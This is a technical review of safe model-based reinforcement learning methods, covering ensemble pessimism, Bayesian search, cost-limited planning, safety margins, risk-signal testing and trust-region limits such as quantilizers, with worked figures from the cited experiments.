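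A Bayesian agent treats the ensemble as a set of possibilities and maximises the average return over them. It can, for example, try the second machine for ten pulls and keep playing if the machine pays well. The agent loses about 3 payouts if the second machine pays 20% of the time and gains about 40 if it pays 90% of the time.

Without pessimism, the agent needs another way to control inflated values. Ni and colleagues use long rollouts, because the learned value at the end of an H-step rollout is multiplied by γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.97 for 3 steps, 0.53 for 64 steps and 0.006 for 512 steps. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, routinely uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short rollouts fail because they severely overestimate values.

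This is consistent with the chain example, in which the search fails at long horizons. NEUBAY uses a policy to choose each action in the rollout instead of searching over action sequences, so a longer rollout doesn't multiply the number of options. A CEM planner that extended its horizon would have a much harder search problem.

Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and achieved the best result on seven. On realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data, or with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues still keep some caution by using ensemble disagreement to end a rollout when the model becomes too uncertain. The approach also depends on the agent being able to experiment after deployment. That's fine for slot machines, but a good average return isn't enough when trying an unknown option could break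 a safety limit.

### Updating beliefs about the models during the search

*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the Bayesian approach with search. Its method, BA-MCTS, starts with equal weights for every model in an ensemble. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, if three models assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the first outcome, those become their weights. After a second step with the same probabilities, the weights are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The tree search carries these weights along each imagined path, and the algorithm trains a policy on the results, so the deployed agent doesn't need to search.

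Weighting the models this way gave more accurate predictions than treating them equally on 10 of 12 D4RL datasets. BA-MCTS averaged 80.25 across the 12 datasets, compared with 76.50 for MOBILE. This lead is uncertain because Chen and colleagues reran MOBILE and got 8.0 on one Hopper dataset, where Sims and colleagues list 31.9. MOBILE averages 80.0 with the scores Sims and colleagues list.

The gains were larger on three simulated fusion-reactor control tasks, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better. BA-MCTS averaged −20.6, compared with −60.5 for CQL and −71.0 for the offline method that BA-MCTS builds on. Updating the weights without the tree search scored −28.0, so most of the improvement over that offline method came from updating the weights.

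BA-MCTS also uses pessimism, subtracting from each reward a penalty based on how much the models disagree about the value of the next step. Removing the penalty lowered the average score. Chen and colleagues explain that reweighting can't help in regions where every model is wrong. They also prove that, as the number of simulations grows, the search's value estimate approaches the best achievable value in the penalised model, up to an error from the learned values at the ends of its branches. The proof covers only the penalised model, so it doesn't guarantee that a larger search improves the true outcome.

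## Overestimating safety costs and adding margins

With a penalty on return, a planner can still choose a dangerous plan if its predicted reward is high enough. A safety limit prevents this by requiring the planner to also predict each plan's safety cost and reject any plan that would exceed the limit. A long search tends to find plans whose safety cost the model underestimates, so the usual countermeasures are to overestimate that cost on purpose or keep some distance from the limit.

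### Return under a cost limit

The standard formulation is a constrained Markov decision process. At every step, the agent earns a reward r and incurs a safety cost c, for example 1 if it touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Its task is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗr] subject to E[Σ γᵗc] ≤ C,

where C is the cost limit. Some papers call C a "safety budget", but it has nothing to do with the search budget. The cost limit is the amount of harm the user will accept, and it stays the same however hard the planner searches.

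This kind of limit applies to an average. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and costs aren't discounted, then C = 0.1 allows a collision in one of every ten episodes. Stricter formulations aim for a violation rate of zero.

Let ĉ be a plan's predicted safety cost, u the uncertainty of that prediction, and C the cost limit. A planner can inflate the cost and require ĉ + κu ≤ C, or it can add a margin m and require ĉ ≤ C − m. If u is the same for every plan, the two rules are identical, with m = κu. Inflating the cost is therefore better than a fixed margin only if u is larger for the plans that are actually more dangerous. Unlike a penalty on return, either rule can reject every plan if κ or m is too large, even though the agent still has to act.

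### The worst case over several models

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an early planner of this type. It ran each plan through an ensemble of four or five models and, at every step, used the highest safety cost any model predicted. If some plans met the safety constraint, the cross-entropy method (CEM) refitted to up to 12 of them with the highest reward. If none did, it refitted to the 12 plans with the lowest safety cost.

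They tested this on four Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal around hazards. Over the first 10,000 training steps, the robot committed 16, 231, 7 and 96 violations, compared with 184, 746, 104 and 578 using ordinary CEM with a large penalty for predicted violations. That baseline used the same ensemble, so much of the improvement may come from filtering out unsafe plans rather than from taking the worst case. Near a hazard, perhaps 5 of the 500 sampled plans are safe. The penalty method fills the other seven elite places with unsafe plans, which pull the next round towards the hazard. The filter refits to only the five safe plans.

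Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a general bound of this type in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* With high probability, the true chance of harm from any action is at most the highest chance given by any theory in a set of plausible ones, provided the true theory had a nonzero prior probability. In their test on a simple slot-machine problem, a guardrail rejected almost every action when it kept many theories in the set.

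An ensemble of five networks is a much smaller set, and all five can make the same mistake.

### CAP's inflated cost

CAP, short for "conservative and adaptive penalty", applies MOPO's argument to safety costs. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the safety cost c(s,a) with

c(s,a) + γβu(s,a),

where β is a bound on the expected future safety cost from any state under any policy. If u is never smaller than the total variation distance between model and reality, as in MOPO, any policy that meets the limit with inflated costs also meets it in reality, however hard the algorithm searches.

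The theorem assumes that β exists, which is easy to satisfy when the cost of each step is bounded. The condition on u is much harder. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that the following choice is large enough everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ:

u(s,a) = √( |S|/(8n(s,a)) · ln(4|S||A|/δ) ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n(s,a) is how often the data contain that pair.

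This penalty is very large even in small problems. Ma and colleagues' test gridworld has 64 states and 4 actions, so with δ = 0.05 the formula gives 8.9/√n. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless until the agent has tried an action about 80 times in a state. Over a whole run, the agent collected 15,000 samples, an average of about 59 for each of the 256 state-action pairs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty this large may leave no feasible policy.

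### Tuning the penalty from observed costs

In practice, CAP treats the size of the penalty as a weight κ and adjusts it after every episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(observed cost − C)).

With α = 0.01 and a limit of 152, an episode with a cost of 172 raises κ by 0.2, and one with a cost of 142 lowers it by 0.1.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 random gridworlds, updating the policy 30 times in each. With no penalty, an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the limit. Fixed weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 reduced this to 6.0, 2.2 and 0.7, while the adaptive weight produced no violations and a higher return than any of those three. They present this as support for the theorem, but the agent used a tuned weight instead of the theorem's 8.9, so the result is better evidence for the tuning.

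The larger tests used constrained CEM. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot has a speed limit, and in Car-Racing, a car must never skid.

| Weight κ | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah safety cost (limit 152) | HalfCheetah violations in 100 episodes | Car-Racing return | Car-Racing violations in 200 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
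| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |

A fixed weight of 1 was slightly safer than the adaptive weight on HalfCheetah, but it earned a quarter less reward. On Car-Racing, agents trained with the weights that led to fewer violations than the adaptive one hardly learned to drive.

The tuning rule lowers κ whenever the agent is below the limit, so the agent tends to cause as much harm as the limit allows. That's reasonable for wear on a motor but not for collisions with people. With a limit of zero, the observed cost can never be below the limit, so κ never falls and rises only after a violation.

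Ma and colleagues used one search budget per task, with five rounds of 500 sequences on HalfCheetah and ten rounds of 1,000 on Car-Racing. In principle, the tuning could adapt to a larger search, but only after the agent committed the extra violations that would raise κ. If a developer tunes κ at one budget, freezes it and then uses faster hardware to search more, the tuning offers no protection against the larger search.

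### A fallback policy in SOOPER

When too few plans meet the limit, CAP's planner refits to those with the lowest predicted safety cost, which may still be dangerous. SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), instead switches to a fallback policy that is cautious but safe. Such a policy can come from a simulator or from offline training with heavy penalties. At each step t, the agent does the following:

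1. **Propose.** The policy in training proposes an action.
2. **Estimate.** The agent estimates the safety cost of taking this action once and then following the fallback policy. The estimate adds λ times the ensemble's disagreement to the cost of every step.
3. **Compare.** The agent multiplies the estimate by γᵗ and adds the cost so far. If the total is below the limit, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses.

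Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, and γᵗ is 0.9. If the estimate is 3, the total is 8.7 and the agent goes ahead. If the estimate is 5, the total is 10.5 and the fallback policy takes over.

The timing matters because a fallback policy is useful only while it can still keep the agent safe. The check also seems harder for a search to exploit than a check on a whole plan. It assumes that the fallback policy takes over after one action, so the estimated cost doesn't change if the model wrongly predicts that step 8 of a plan is safe. A search could still favour single actions whose estimated cost is too low. SOOPER's experiments don't test whether a search could exploit the check, because SOOPER trains a policy in the model and doesn't search at decision time.

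Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule meets the limit in every episode, whatever policy proposes the actions. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars everywhere, that they are smooth with Gaussian noise, and that the fallback policy meets the limit. The proof also requires a λ that includes the same large factor, γ/(1 − γ), as MOPO's. The practical version uses the standard deviation of an ensemble and a λ that the user chooses.

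During training, a simulated rollout ends as soon as the check would trigger. The algorithm then credits the rollout with a low estimate of what the fallback policy would earn, so the new policy learns to avoid triggering the check when it can safely do better.

SOOPER kept its average safety cost within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy. Its return matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled car driving around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward over five runs and again kept to the limit. The simulated costs are averages over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

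Wendl and colleagues also varied λ on a task where a cart swings a pole upright. Larger values kept the agent within the limit more reliably but lowered its return.

### Violation rates at two search budgets

Younger's *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* gives the most direct evidence on how violations change with the search budget. In its experiments, a robot drives to a series of goals, and the episode ends if the robot enters a hazard. PointGoal1 has 8 hazards in a 3 × 3 metre region. PointGoal2 has 10 hazards and 10 vases in a 4 × 4 metre region, and touching a vase is also a violation.

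A network predicts the distance to the nearest possible violation, and the planner subtracts a margin ε from this distance to get h. A plan passes only if it meets a control barrier condition, h(next step) ≥ 0.95·h(this step), throughout. The robot can therefore approach an obstacle only slowly. The planner ranks any plan that meets this condition above every plan that doesn't.

CEM and MPPI planned ten steps ahead, with six rounds of either 512 or 65,536 sequences, and replanned at every step. With the larger search, CEM's violation rate on PointGoal1 rose by 8 percentage points to 0.26, and MPPI's rose by 1 point to 0.24. On PointGoal2, violation rates barely changed, and returns rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for CEM and from 0.39 to 0.51 for MPPI.

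Each rate on PointGoal1 comes from about 120 episodes, with 30 layouts at each of four margins. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval is about −2 to +18 points for CEM's 8-point rise and about −10 to +12 points for MPPI's 1-point rise, so neither is statistically significant. Detecting a true rise from 18% to 26% with 80% probability would take about 420 episodes at each budget.

The planners faced the same layouts at both budgets, so a paired test could be more precise. If fewer than about a fifth of the episodes changed outcome, the test would put CEM's rise just above zero. But the 120 episodes are not fully independent, because every margin used the same 30 layouts.

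The results don't show that the curve is flat, either. Search increased by a factor of 128, or 2.1 tenfold increases, so CEM's interval is consistent with anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 9 points per tenfold increase. These planners already had margins of 0.1 to 0.5 metres, so any rise would have occurred despite a countermeasure.

A more specific sign of overoptimization is a violation that the model failed to predict. Younger counts violations for which no plan in the previous ten steps had failed the barrier condition in the model. Across six world models, CEM and MPPI together had 11 of these in 1,440 episodes at the small budget and 20 at the large one. An increase is expected if plans exploit model errors, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time if budget had no effect.

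For every planner, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that the model had already marked as unsafe. Usually, the planner executed such a plan because it had found none that the model marked as safe.

More search can help in that situation. If one sequence in 10,000 meets the barrier condition, a sample of 512 includes one about 5% of the time, and a sample of 65,536 almost always does. A larger search can therefore prevent some violations while causing others. The overall violation rate shows only the net effect, so it is useful to count predicted and unpredicted violations separately in a budget sweep.

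Every planner was safer when planning 20 or 30 steps ahead. But each horizon used its own world model, so some of that improvement may have come from the model rather than the longer horizon.

### When a wider margin causes more violations

Younger also varied the margin, using a planner that starts with a small MPPI search and improves the result by solving a series of simpler optimization problems. On PointGoal1, widening the margin from 0 to 0.5 metres cut the violation rate from 57% to 7%. The return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and was about two-thirds lower, at 0.6, with a margin of 0.5 metres.

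On PointGoal2, the violation rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres, where the average return was negative. CEM and MPPI followed the same curves. Each rate comes from only 30 episodes, but the rise from 13% to 43% is statistically significant (the interval for the increase is roughly 9 to 51 points). The pattern also doesn't seem specific to one model, because the violation rate was lowest at 0.1 or 0.2 metres on five of the six world models.

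This is probably because a wide margin leaves little room to move. A violation occurs within 0.2 metres of the centre of a hazard or 0.3 metres of the centre of a vase, so a margin of 0.5 metres excludes a circle of radius 0.7 metres around each hazard and 0.8 metres around each vase. On PointGoal2, the areas of these circles add up to 36 square metres, in a region of 16 square metres. If the circles were placed at random, they would leave about a tenth of the region free, compared with about a quarter on PointGoal1. With a margin of 0.1 metres, about 60% of the region would be free on PointGoal2 and about 80% on PointGoal1.

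A robot already inside a margin has a negative h, so the barrier condition requires it to move outwards at every step. When margins overlap, moving away from one obstacle often means moving towards another. As the margin widened to 0.5 metres, the share of steps on which the optimizer found no safe plan nearby rose from 0% to 26% on PointGoal2 and from 1% to 12% on PointGoal1.

The planner had no fallback for those steps. CEM and MPPI ranked the failing plans by their total violation of the barrier condition, and Younger's planner minimised a similar sum. This sum has no extra term for collisions, so a brief collision can score better than a long but harmless drive through the margins. A simple remedy would be to search with the widest margin first and narrow it if no plan passes. Younger suggests handing over to a fallback controller, as SOOPER does. Switching early, as SOOPER does, would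 matter here too, because a controller that takes over between two vases may have no safe move left.

When violations rise with the search budget, it's worth checking, before widening the margin, how often the planner finds no plan that passes. If this already happens often, a wider margin will probably make things worse.

### Uncertain is not the same as dangerous

Adding an uncertainty term to a safety cost works only if the model is uncertain about the right things. In one experiment in Wang's *Learning from World Feedback*, it wasn't. A robot with a lidar (a laser distance sensor) had to cross a 10 × 10 metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner sampled 50 ten-step action sequences and minimised the sum of the predicted distance to the goal, a small penalty for large actions, and λ times a risk signal. Wang kept the model and planner fixed and compared four risk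 signals, with 200 episodes per setting. The table gives the collision rates.

| Risk signal | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | AUC for predicting collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement about the dynamics | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time until an obstacle is close | 26% | 12% | 11% | not reported |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

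With disagreement as the signal, collisions rose from 26% to 34%. An unpaired calculation gives a 95% interval of about −1 to +17 points for this rise, so the penalty may not have caused any harm. But the interval excludes a reduction of more than about 1 point, which is still a poor result for a safety penalty. The difference at λ = 5 between disagreement (34%) and the trained network (14%) is much clearer (p < 0.0001).

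A model's predictions about a dangerous state can be very confident. A wall is easy to predict, and so is an obstacle the robot has been tracking. The models' predictions disagreed mostly in open areas with little training data, where there was nothing to hit. A penalty on disagreement therefore pushed the robot out of the open and into narrow gaps between familiar obstacles.

Wang measured the correlation between the models' disagreement and the robot's closeness to an obstacle across about 50,000 states. It was 0.11 overall, 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, where the models disagreed slightly less as the robot got closer.

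The network that cut collisions to 14% was a small classifier trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether the robot collided on the next one. The planner added up the classifier's predicted collision probabilities along each plan. This approach needs a record of past collisions, which may be available from a simulator but not from a real vehicle. It's also unclear why the classifier worked so well, because the inputs Wang lists (the robot's position, heading, velocity and action) don't include the obstacles, which were in new places in every episode.

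The planner in this experiment used disagreement in place of a safety cost and had no other term for obstacles, so with λ = 0 it drove towards the goal without accounting for collisions. CAP and SOOPER instead add disagreement to a predicted safety cost, to allow for errors in that prediction. The experiment is strong evidence against using uncertainty as the only measure of danger, but it provides much less evidence about using uncertainty to inflate a separate safety cost.

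Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent sees only part of the situation and a small change in action can turn a safe outcome into a failure. Where the agent observes everything and the dynamics are smooth, Wang expects uncertainty penalties to behave more sensibly. The experiment was small, with one environment, 50 candidates per decision and an ensemble of three models. It tested the risk signals at only one search budget, so it can't show whether the trained network would still work against a planner that searched much harder.

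### Testing a risk signal against real outcomes

A developer can test whether a risk signal tracks danger before using it in a planner. Wang proposes measuring the signal on held-out data with known outcomes and rejecting it if its absolute correlation with harm is below 0.3 or its AUC is below 0.65. Disagreement would have failed both tests, at 0.11 and 0.60. A signal that passes should get the smallest weight that meets the safety target, and the developer should keep checking it after deployment.

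The thresholds come from a single environment, so they are only a rough guide. The sign of the correlation also matters, because a strong negative correlation would be large enough to pass the test but would mean that the penalty steers the agent towards danger.

Held-out data mostly contain ordinary behaviour, while a long search selects unusual plans. A more demanding version of the test would use the planner's own output:

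1. **Collect plans.** Run the search at the largest budget of interest and keep candidates from its last round.
2. **Drop the plans that already fail.** Keep only those whose predicted safety cost is within the limit. The planner rejects the rest anyway, so the signal has to find the dangerous plans among those that pass.
3. **Execute them in a simulator** and record which ones cause a violation.
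4. **Compute the signal from the model's predictions,** as the planner would, and measure its AUC against the recorded violations.

A cost function's accuracy can drop sharply when it is applied to predicted outcomes instead of real ones. Jia and colleagues' Metaworld cost function, for example, worked well on images of real outcomes but hardly better than chance on the model's predictions.

The test needs a fair number of violations. With 50 violating and 50 safe plans, an AUC of 0.65 has a 95% interval of about ±0.11, which is too wide to distinguish a weak signal from a useless one. With 500 of each, the interval is about ±0.03.

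The developer should then repeat the test with the penalty on, at several search budgets. If the AUC falls towards 0.5 as the budget grows, the search is finding violations that the signal misses, and the planner needs a different signal.

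## Limiting how far a plan may leave the data

Penalties and margins work only if some signal, such as ensemble disagreement, is high for plans the model gets wrong. Another option is to keep the planner close to the recorded behaviour, where the model is usually accurate. Researchers use "trust region" for three limits that behave very differently as the search grows.

### Three limits with the same name

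Some optimizers limit how far a plan can move in one update. Younger's planner, for example, has to keep each step short because it solves a simplified problem that is accurate only near the current plan. The plan can still move far from the data because each step starts where the last one ended, so a step limit at best delays overoptimization. A planner that moves at most 0.1 units per round can be 3 units from its starting point after 30 rounds.

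A penalty on distance from a reference policy does tie the plan to the data. The reference policy is usually a model of how the recorded agent behaved. Kim and colleagues use a planner that picks each action with probability proportional to

π(a)·exp(û(a)/β),

where π(a) is the action's probability under the reference policy and û(a) is its predicted utility. With a very large β the planner copies the reference policy, and as β approaches zero it picks the action with the highest predicted utility. This rule maximises the average predicted utility minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. (Developers often use the same penalty when training language models.)

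How well the penalty protects the planner depends on how wrong the model is. Suppose β is 1, 1 in 1,000 of the reference policy's plans is exploiting, and all its other plans have the same predicted utility. If the model overrates the exploiting plans by 5, the planner picks one 13% of the time. If it overrates them by 10, this rises to 96%.

A hard cap avoids this problem by forbidding the planner to make any plan more than M times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This is much stricter than limiting the KL divergence, which is an average. A cap of M = 50 keeps the KL divergence at or below ln 50, or about 3.9. In this example, a planner with that cap could pick exploiting plans at most 5% of the time, but a planner limited only to a KL divergence of 3.9 could pick them 66% of the time.

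### Why a cap can produce a plateau

Let D(a) be the probability of plan *a* under the reference policy and P(a) its probability under the planner. The cap requires P(a) ≤ M·D(a) for every plan. Adding this up over all the plans that fail gives

P(failure) ≤ M·D(failure).

With M = 50 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the failure rate is at most 5%. This holds at any search budget, however badly the model misjudges the failing plans.

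The bound is useful only for failures that the reference policy rarely causes. These may include collisions, but usually not failures to reach a particular goal, because most of the recorded behaviour was directed at other goals.

The same argument applies to model errors. If the model badly underestimates the cost of 0.1% of held-out plans from the reference policy, it does so for at most 5% of the plans that a planner with M = 50 picks.

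A planner can enforce the cap by sampling N plans from the reference policy, ranking them by predicted cost, and picking one at random from the best N/M. If plans from the reference policy fail with probability b, then N·b of the samples fail on average. Even if all of these rank among the best N/M, the chance of picking a failing plan is at most M·b.

In the earlier example of exploiting plans that always win, the failure rates are:

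| Plans sampled | Picking the best plan | Picking at random from the best 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 5% |

Picking the best of N samples also limits how much likelier a plan can become than under the reference policy, but the limit is a factor of N, so it loosens as the search grows. CEM can loosen it much faster. The released planners keep the best tenth of the candidates in each round, so if CEM refitted exactly to those candidates, each round could make a plan up to ten times likelier. After three rounds, a failure with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 could become certain. In practice, CEM refits a Gaussian, which can also sample plans that the reference policy would never produce.

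### What quantilizers cost and assume

A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, and its cap is M = 1/q. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea in *Quantilizers*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

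The cap restricts good plans as much as bad ones. If the reference policy solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a planner with M = 50 solves it at most 0.5% of the time. To reach 90% success, the planner needs a reference policy that succeeds at least 1.8% of the time.

A quantilizer also gives up some performance when the model is right. If the scores are accurate and normally distributed, the best of 10,000 plans is about 3.9 standard deviations above average, while a random plan from the top 2% is about 2.4 above. Sampling more plans hardly changes the second figure, so both the gains and the harm from search level off.

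The guarantee also assumes that failures are rare in the reference distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption for human demonstrations, arguing that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is weaker for data from random actions or an unreliable controller. A developer can check the failure rate directly, but showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 plans with no failures.

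Replanning weakens the bound. If each search can fail up to 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in an episode with ten searches can reach about 40%. This still assumes that the base rate stays at 1 in 1,000 in every situation the earlier plans lead to. Capping each step of a plan separately is even weaker, because a cap of 50 on each of five steps lets the whole plan become about 300 million times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

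### Clipping actions to the range of the data

A much simpler limit is to clip every sampled action to the range found in the training data. Tian and colleagues tested this with CEM at the released budget of 300 candidates and 30 rounds, without replanning.

| Task | Success, no clipping | Success, clipping | Adversarial rate, no clipping | Adversarial rate, clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
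| Wall | 0.39 | 0.52 | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.61 | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.70 | 7% | 1% |

Clipping helped on Wall, where the exploiting plans use actions that are too large. But the planner reached 0.52 with clipping, which is still below the 0.56 it reaches without clipping if it stops after 11 rounds.

These figures also imply what share of problems the planner solved at any point in its search. On Wall, this was about 82% with or without clipping, so clipping only reduced the number of solutions the planner later lost. On TwoRoom, clipping lowered the share from about 83% to 71%. The planner then kept almost every solution it found, but it found fewer, presumably because some goals need larger actions to reach in time.

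On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range to begin with. The plans that exploit the model combine ordinary actions into a sequence that it mispredicts, so no limit on single actions can exclude them.

Limiting the predicted states doesn't solve this either. Tian and colleagues measured the distance from each plan's predicted final state to the nearest training example. This distance separated failed plans from successful ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The model predicts an ordinary outcome for a plan that fails, so a test of whether a plan stays close to the training data has to consider the actions and states together.

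### Penalising unfamiliar trajectories

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) penalize unfamiliar combinations of states and actions. They add noise to short windows of recorded states and actions, and train a network g, called a denoising autoencoder, to remove it. During planning, each window x of a candidate plan incurs a penalty of α‖g(x) − x‖². The penalty is large for windows unlike the training data because the network tends to change them a lot.

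An ideal denoiser moves x by σ² times the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, where σ is the noise level. The penalty therefore measures how steeply the log-density changes at x, so it can miss plans that are far from the data. Halfway between two equal clusters of data, the density is low but its gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero. Boney and colleagues note that a plan halfway between two good plans can be very bad, for example when a robot could step with either foot.

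They plot predicted and true reward over the planning iterations, with and without the penalty, for one decision in each of two tasks. On Cartpole, which has one action dimension, the planner doesn't exploit the model and the penalty makes little difference. On HalfCheetah, which has six, gradient search without the penalty easily exploits the model's errors, and the penalty prevents this. The effect with CEM is smaller but still visible. The plots are direct evidence of how reward changes during planning, but they cover only two decisions, so they don't show how often the penalty works or whether it would still work in a much longer search.

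A test on a chemical reactor used a very long search. The planner ran 10,000 gradient steps to set three valves over 300 time steps, with the goal of raising output from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. Without the penalty, it changed the valves abruptly, and the pressure exceeded its limit in the simulator. With the penalty, predictions stayed close to reality and the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than with the original hand-designed controllers. Again, this result comes from a single plan at a single search budget.

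Boney and colleagues also replanned at every step on HalfCheetah, running five episodes with each of three trained models. CEM's average return was 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the 15 episodes, the 95% interval for the gain is about −200 to +4,200. Gradient search failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it.

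They point out that replanning can make exploitation worse when each search starts from the previous solution, because the planner then effectively runs more iterations per action. A budget sweep with warm starts should therefore count the iterations carried over from earlier searches.

The penalty also discourages exploration. When the agent learned from scratch, it developed a good running gait within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten and never matched the best ensemble-based agent.

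### Searching near a learned prior

Several recent planners start from behaviour learned from the data instead of a broad Gaussian. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) explains why this helps at first. It bounds the model's one-step prediction error on the planner's first candidates by its error on the training data plus a term for the mismatch between the two distributions. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its distribution. *Back on Track* (2026) centres CEM's samples on a trained policy's action and finds that this reduces model exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

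Other planners therefore keep the limit on throughout the search. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) added a second level of planning to LeWM. The upper level searches over macro-actions, which are learned codes for chunks of ordinary actions, and passes subgoals to the original planner. When CEM chose the macro-actions, the error in the predicted first subgoal was 0.347, compared with 0.081 for recorded macro-actions, yet the predicted endpoint was closer to the goal (0.011 against 0.216).

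They then restricted CEM to small changes around macro-action sequences from the training data. On PushT, success rose from 38.7% to 48.7% for goals 50 steps away and from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away. LeWM without the upper level scored 52.7% and 18.0%, so adding the restriction alone was enough to beat it only for the 75-step goals. All of these scores are the best from a sweep of planner settings, so they are somewhat optimistic.

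*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) instead clips each dimension of a macro-action to the middle 96% of recent training values in every CEM round. This is easy to add, but it has the same weakness as clipping ordinary actions, since each value can be typical even when the combination is not.

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, start with a plan from a network trained to predict recorded expert actions, refine it with a gradient method and clip the result to the allowed range. Average success over four tasks was 94.8%, compared with 77.5% for LeWM with CEM. But their planner adds a second term to its objective, based on the decoded final state, so the starting point may not explain the gain. They say their method doesn't certify that a plan stays within the data.

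Liu and colleagues provide the most useful measurements of how success changes with the amount of search. Their planner samples plans from a network trained on recorded trajectories, refines each one with a few gradient steps, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. During refinement, a penalty pulls each plan back towards the plan as first sampled, which limits the total change even when each step is small. On AntMaze, success was 84.0% with no refinement, 94.7% after 2 steps, 91.3% after 10 and 90.7% after 20. Each figure comes from 150 episodes, so the 95% interval for the 4-point fall between 2 and 20 steps is about −2 to +10 points, which fits either a plateau or a slow decline. The older gradient planner, which runs up to 90 steps with no such penalty, succeeded in 72.0% of episodes with the same model.

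Without refinement, their planner picks the best of N sampled plans, so one search can make any plan at most N times as likely as it was under the sampling distribution. Average success across three models was 68.7% with 8 to 16 samples per level and 78.7% with 100 to 200. Loosening the cap still helped at this scale, though these budgets are small compared with CEM's 9,000 plans.

### Limiting the policy and leaving the planner free

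*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the limit in training instead of in the search. TD-MPC2 collects data with its planner but learns values for its policy network, whose actions may be rare in that data. In the paper's measurements, this inflated the values by 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% on a trotting dog and 2,159% on a running humanoid with hands.

Lin and colleagues add a term β·log μ(a) to the policy's training objective, where μ is the planner's action distribution at the time it collected the data. This keeps the policy close to actions whose value can be estimated from the data. They leave the planner unconstrained, arguing that restricting it would harm exploration. The change greatly reduced overestimation and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on humanoid tasks, but the average gain on the DeepMind Control Suite was slight.

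The exact strength of the limit seemed to matter little. On two tasks, a weaker limit and a policy that copied the planner did about as well as the main version. The experiments didn't vary the search budget. The reference μ comes from the agent's own past planners, so it changes as the agent learns. That is reasonable when new data can correct the model, but a frozen model gets no such corrections.

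*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on this method and also changes the training targets and the value the planner adds at the end of each plan.

### Planning less far ahead

A shorter horizon or a stronger discount also limits the planner, because it reduces the influence of distant predictions. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that covers this and many other restrictions. Suppose a planner finds the policy with the highest predicted value in some restricted set. Its loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

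(true value of the best policy − true value of the best allowed policy) + 2 × (largest prediction error for any allowed policy).

A smaller set raises the first term and lowers the second. The bound already assumes the planner searches the set completely, so it still holds with a larger search budget.

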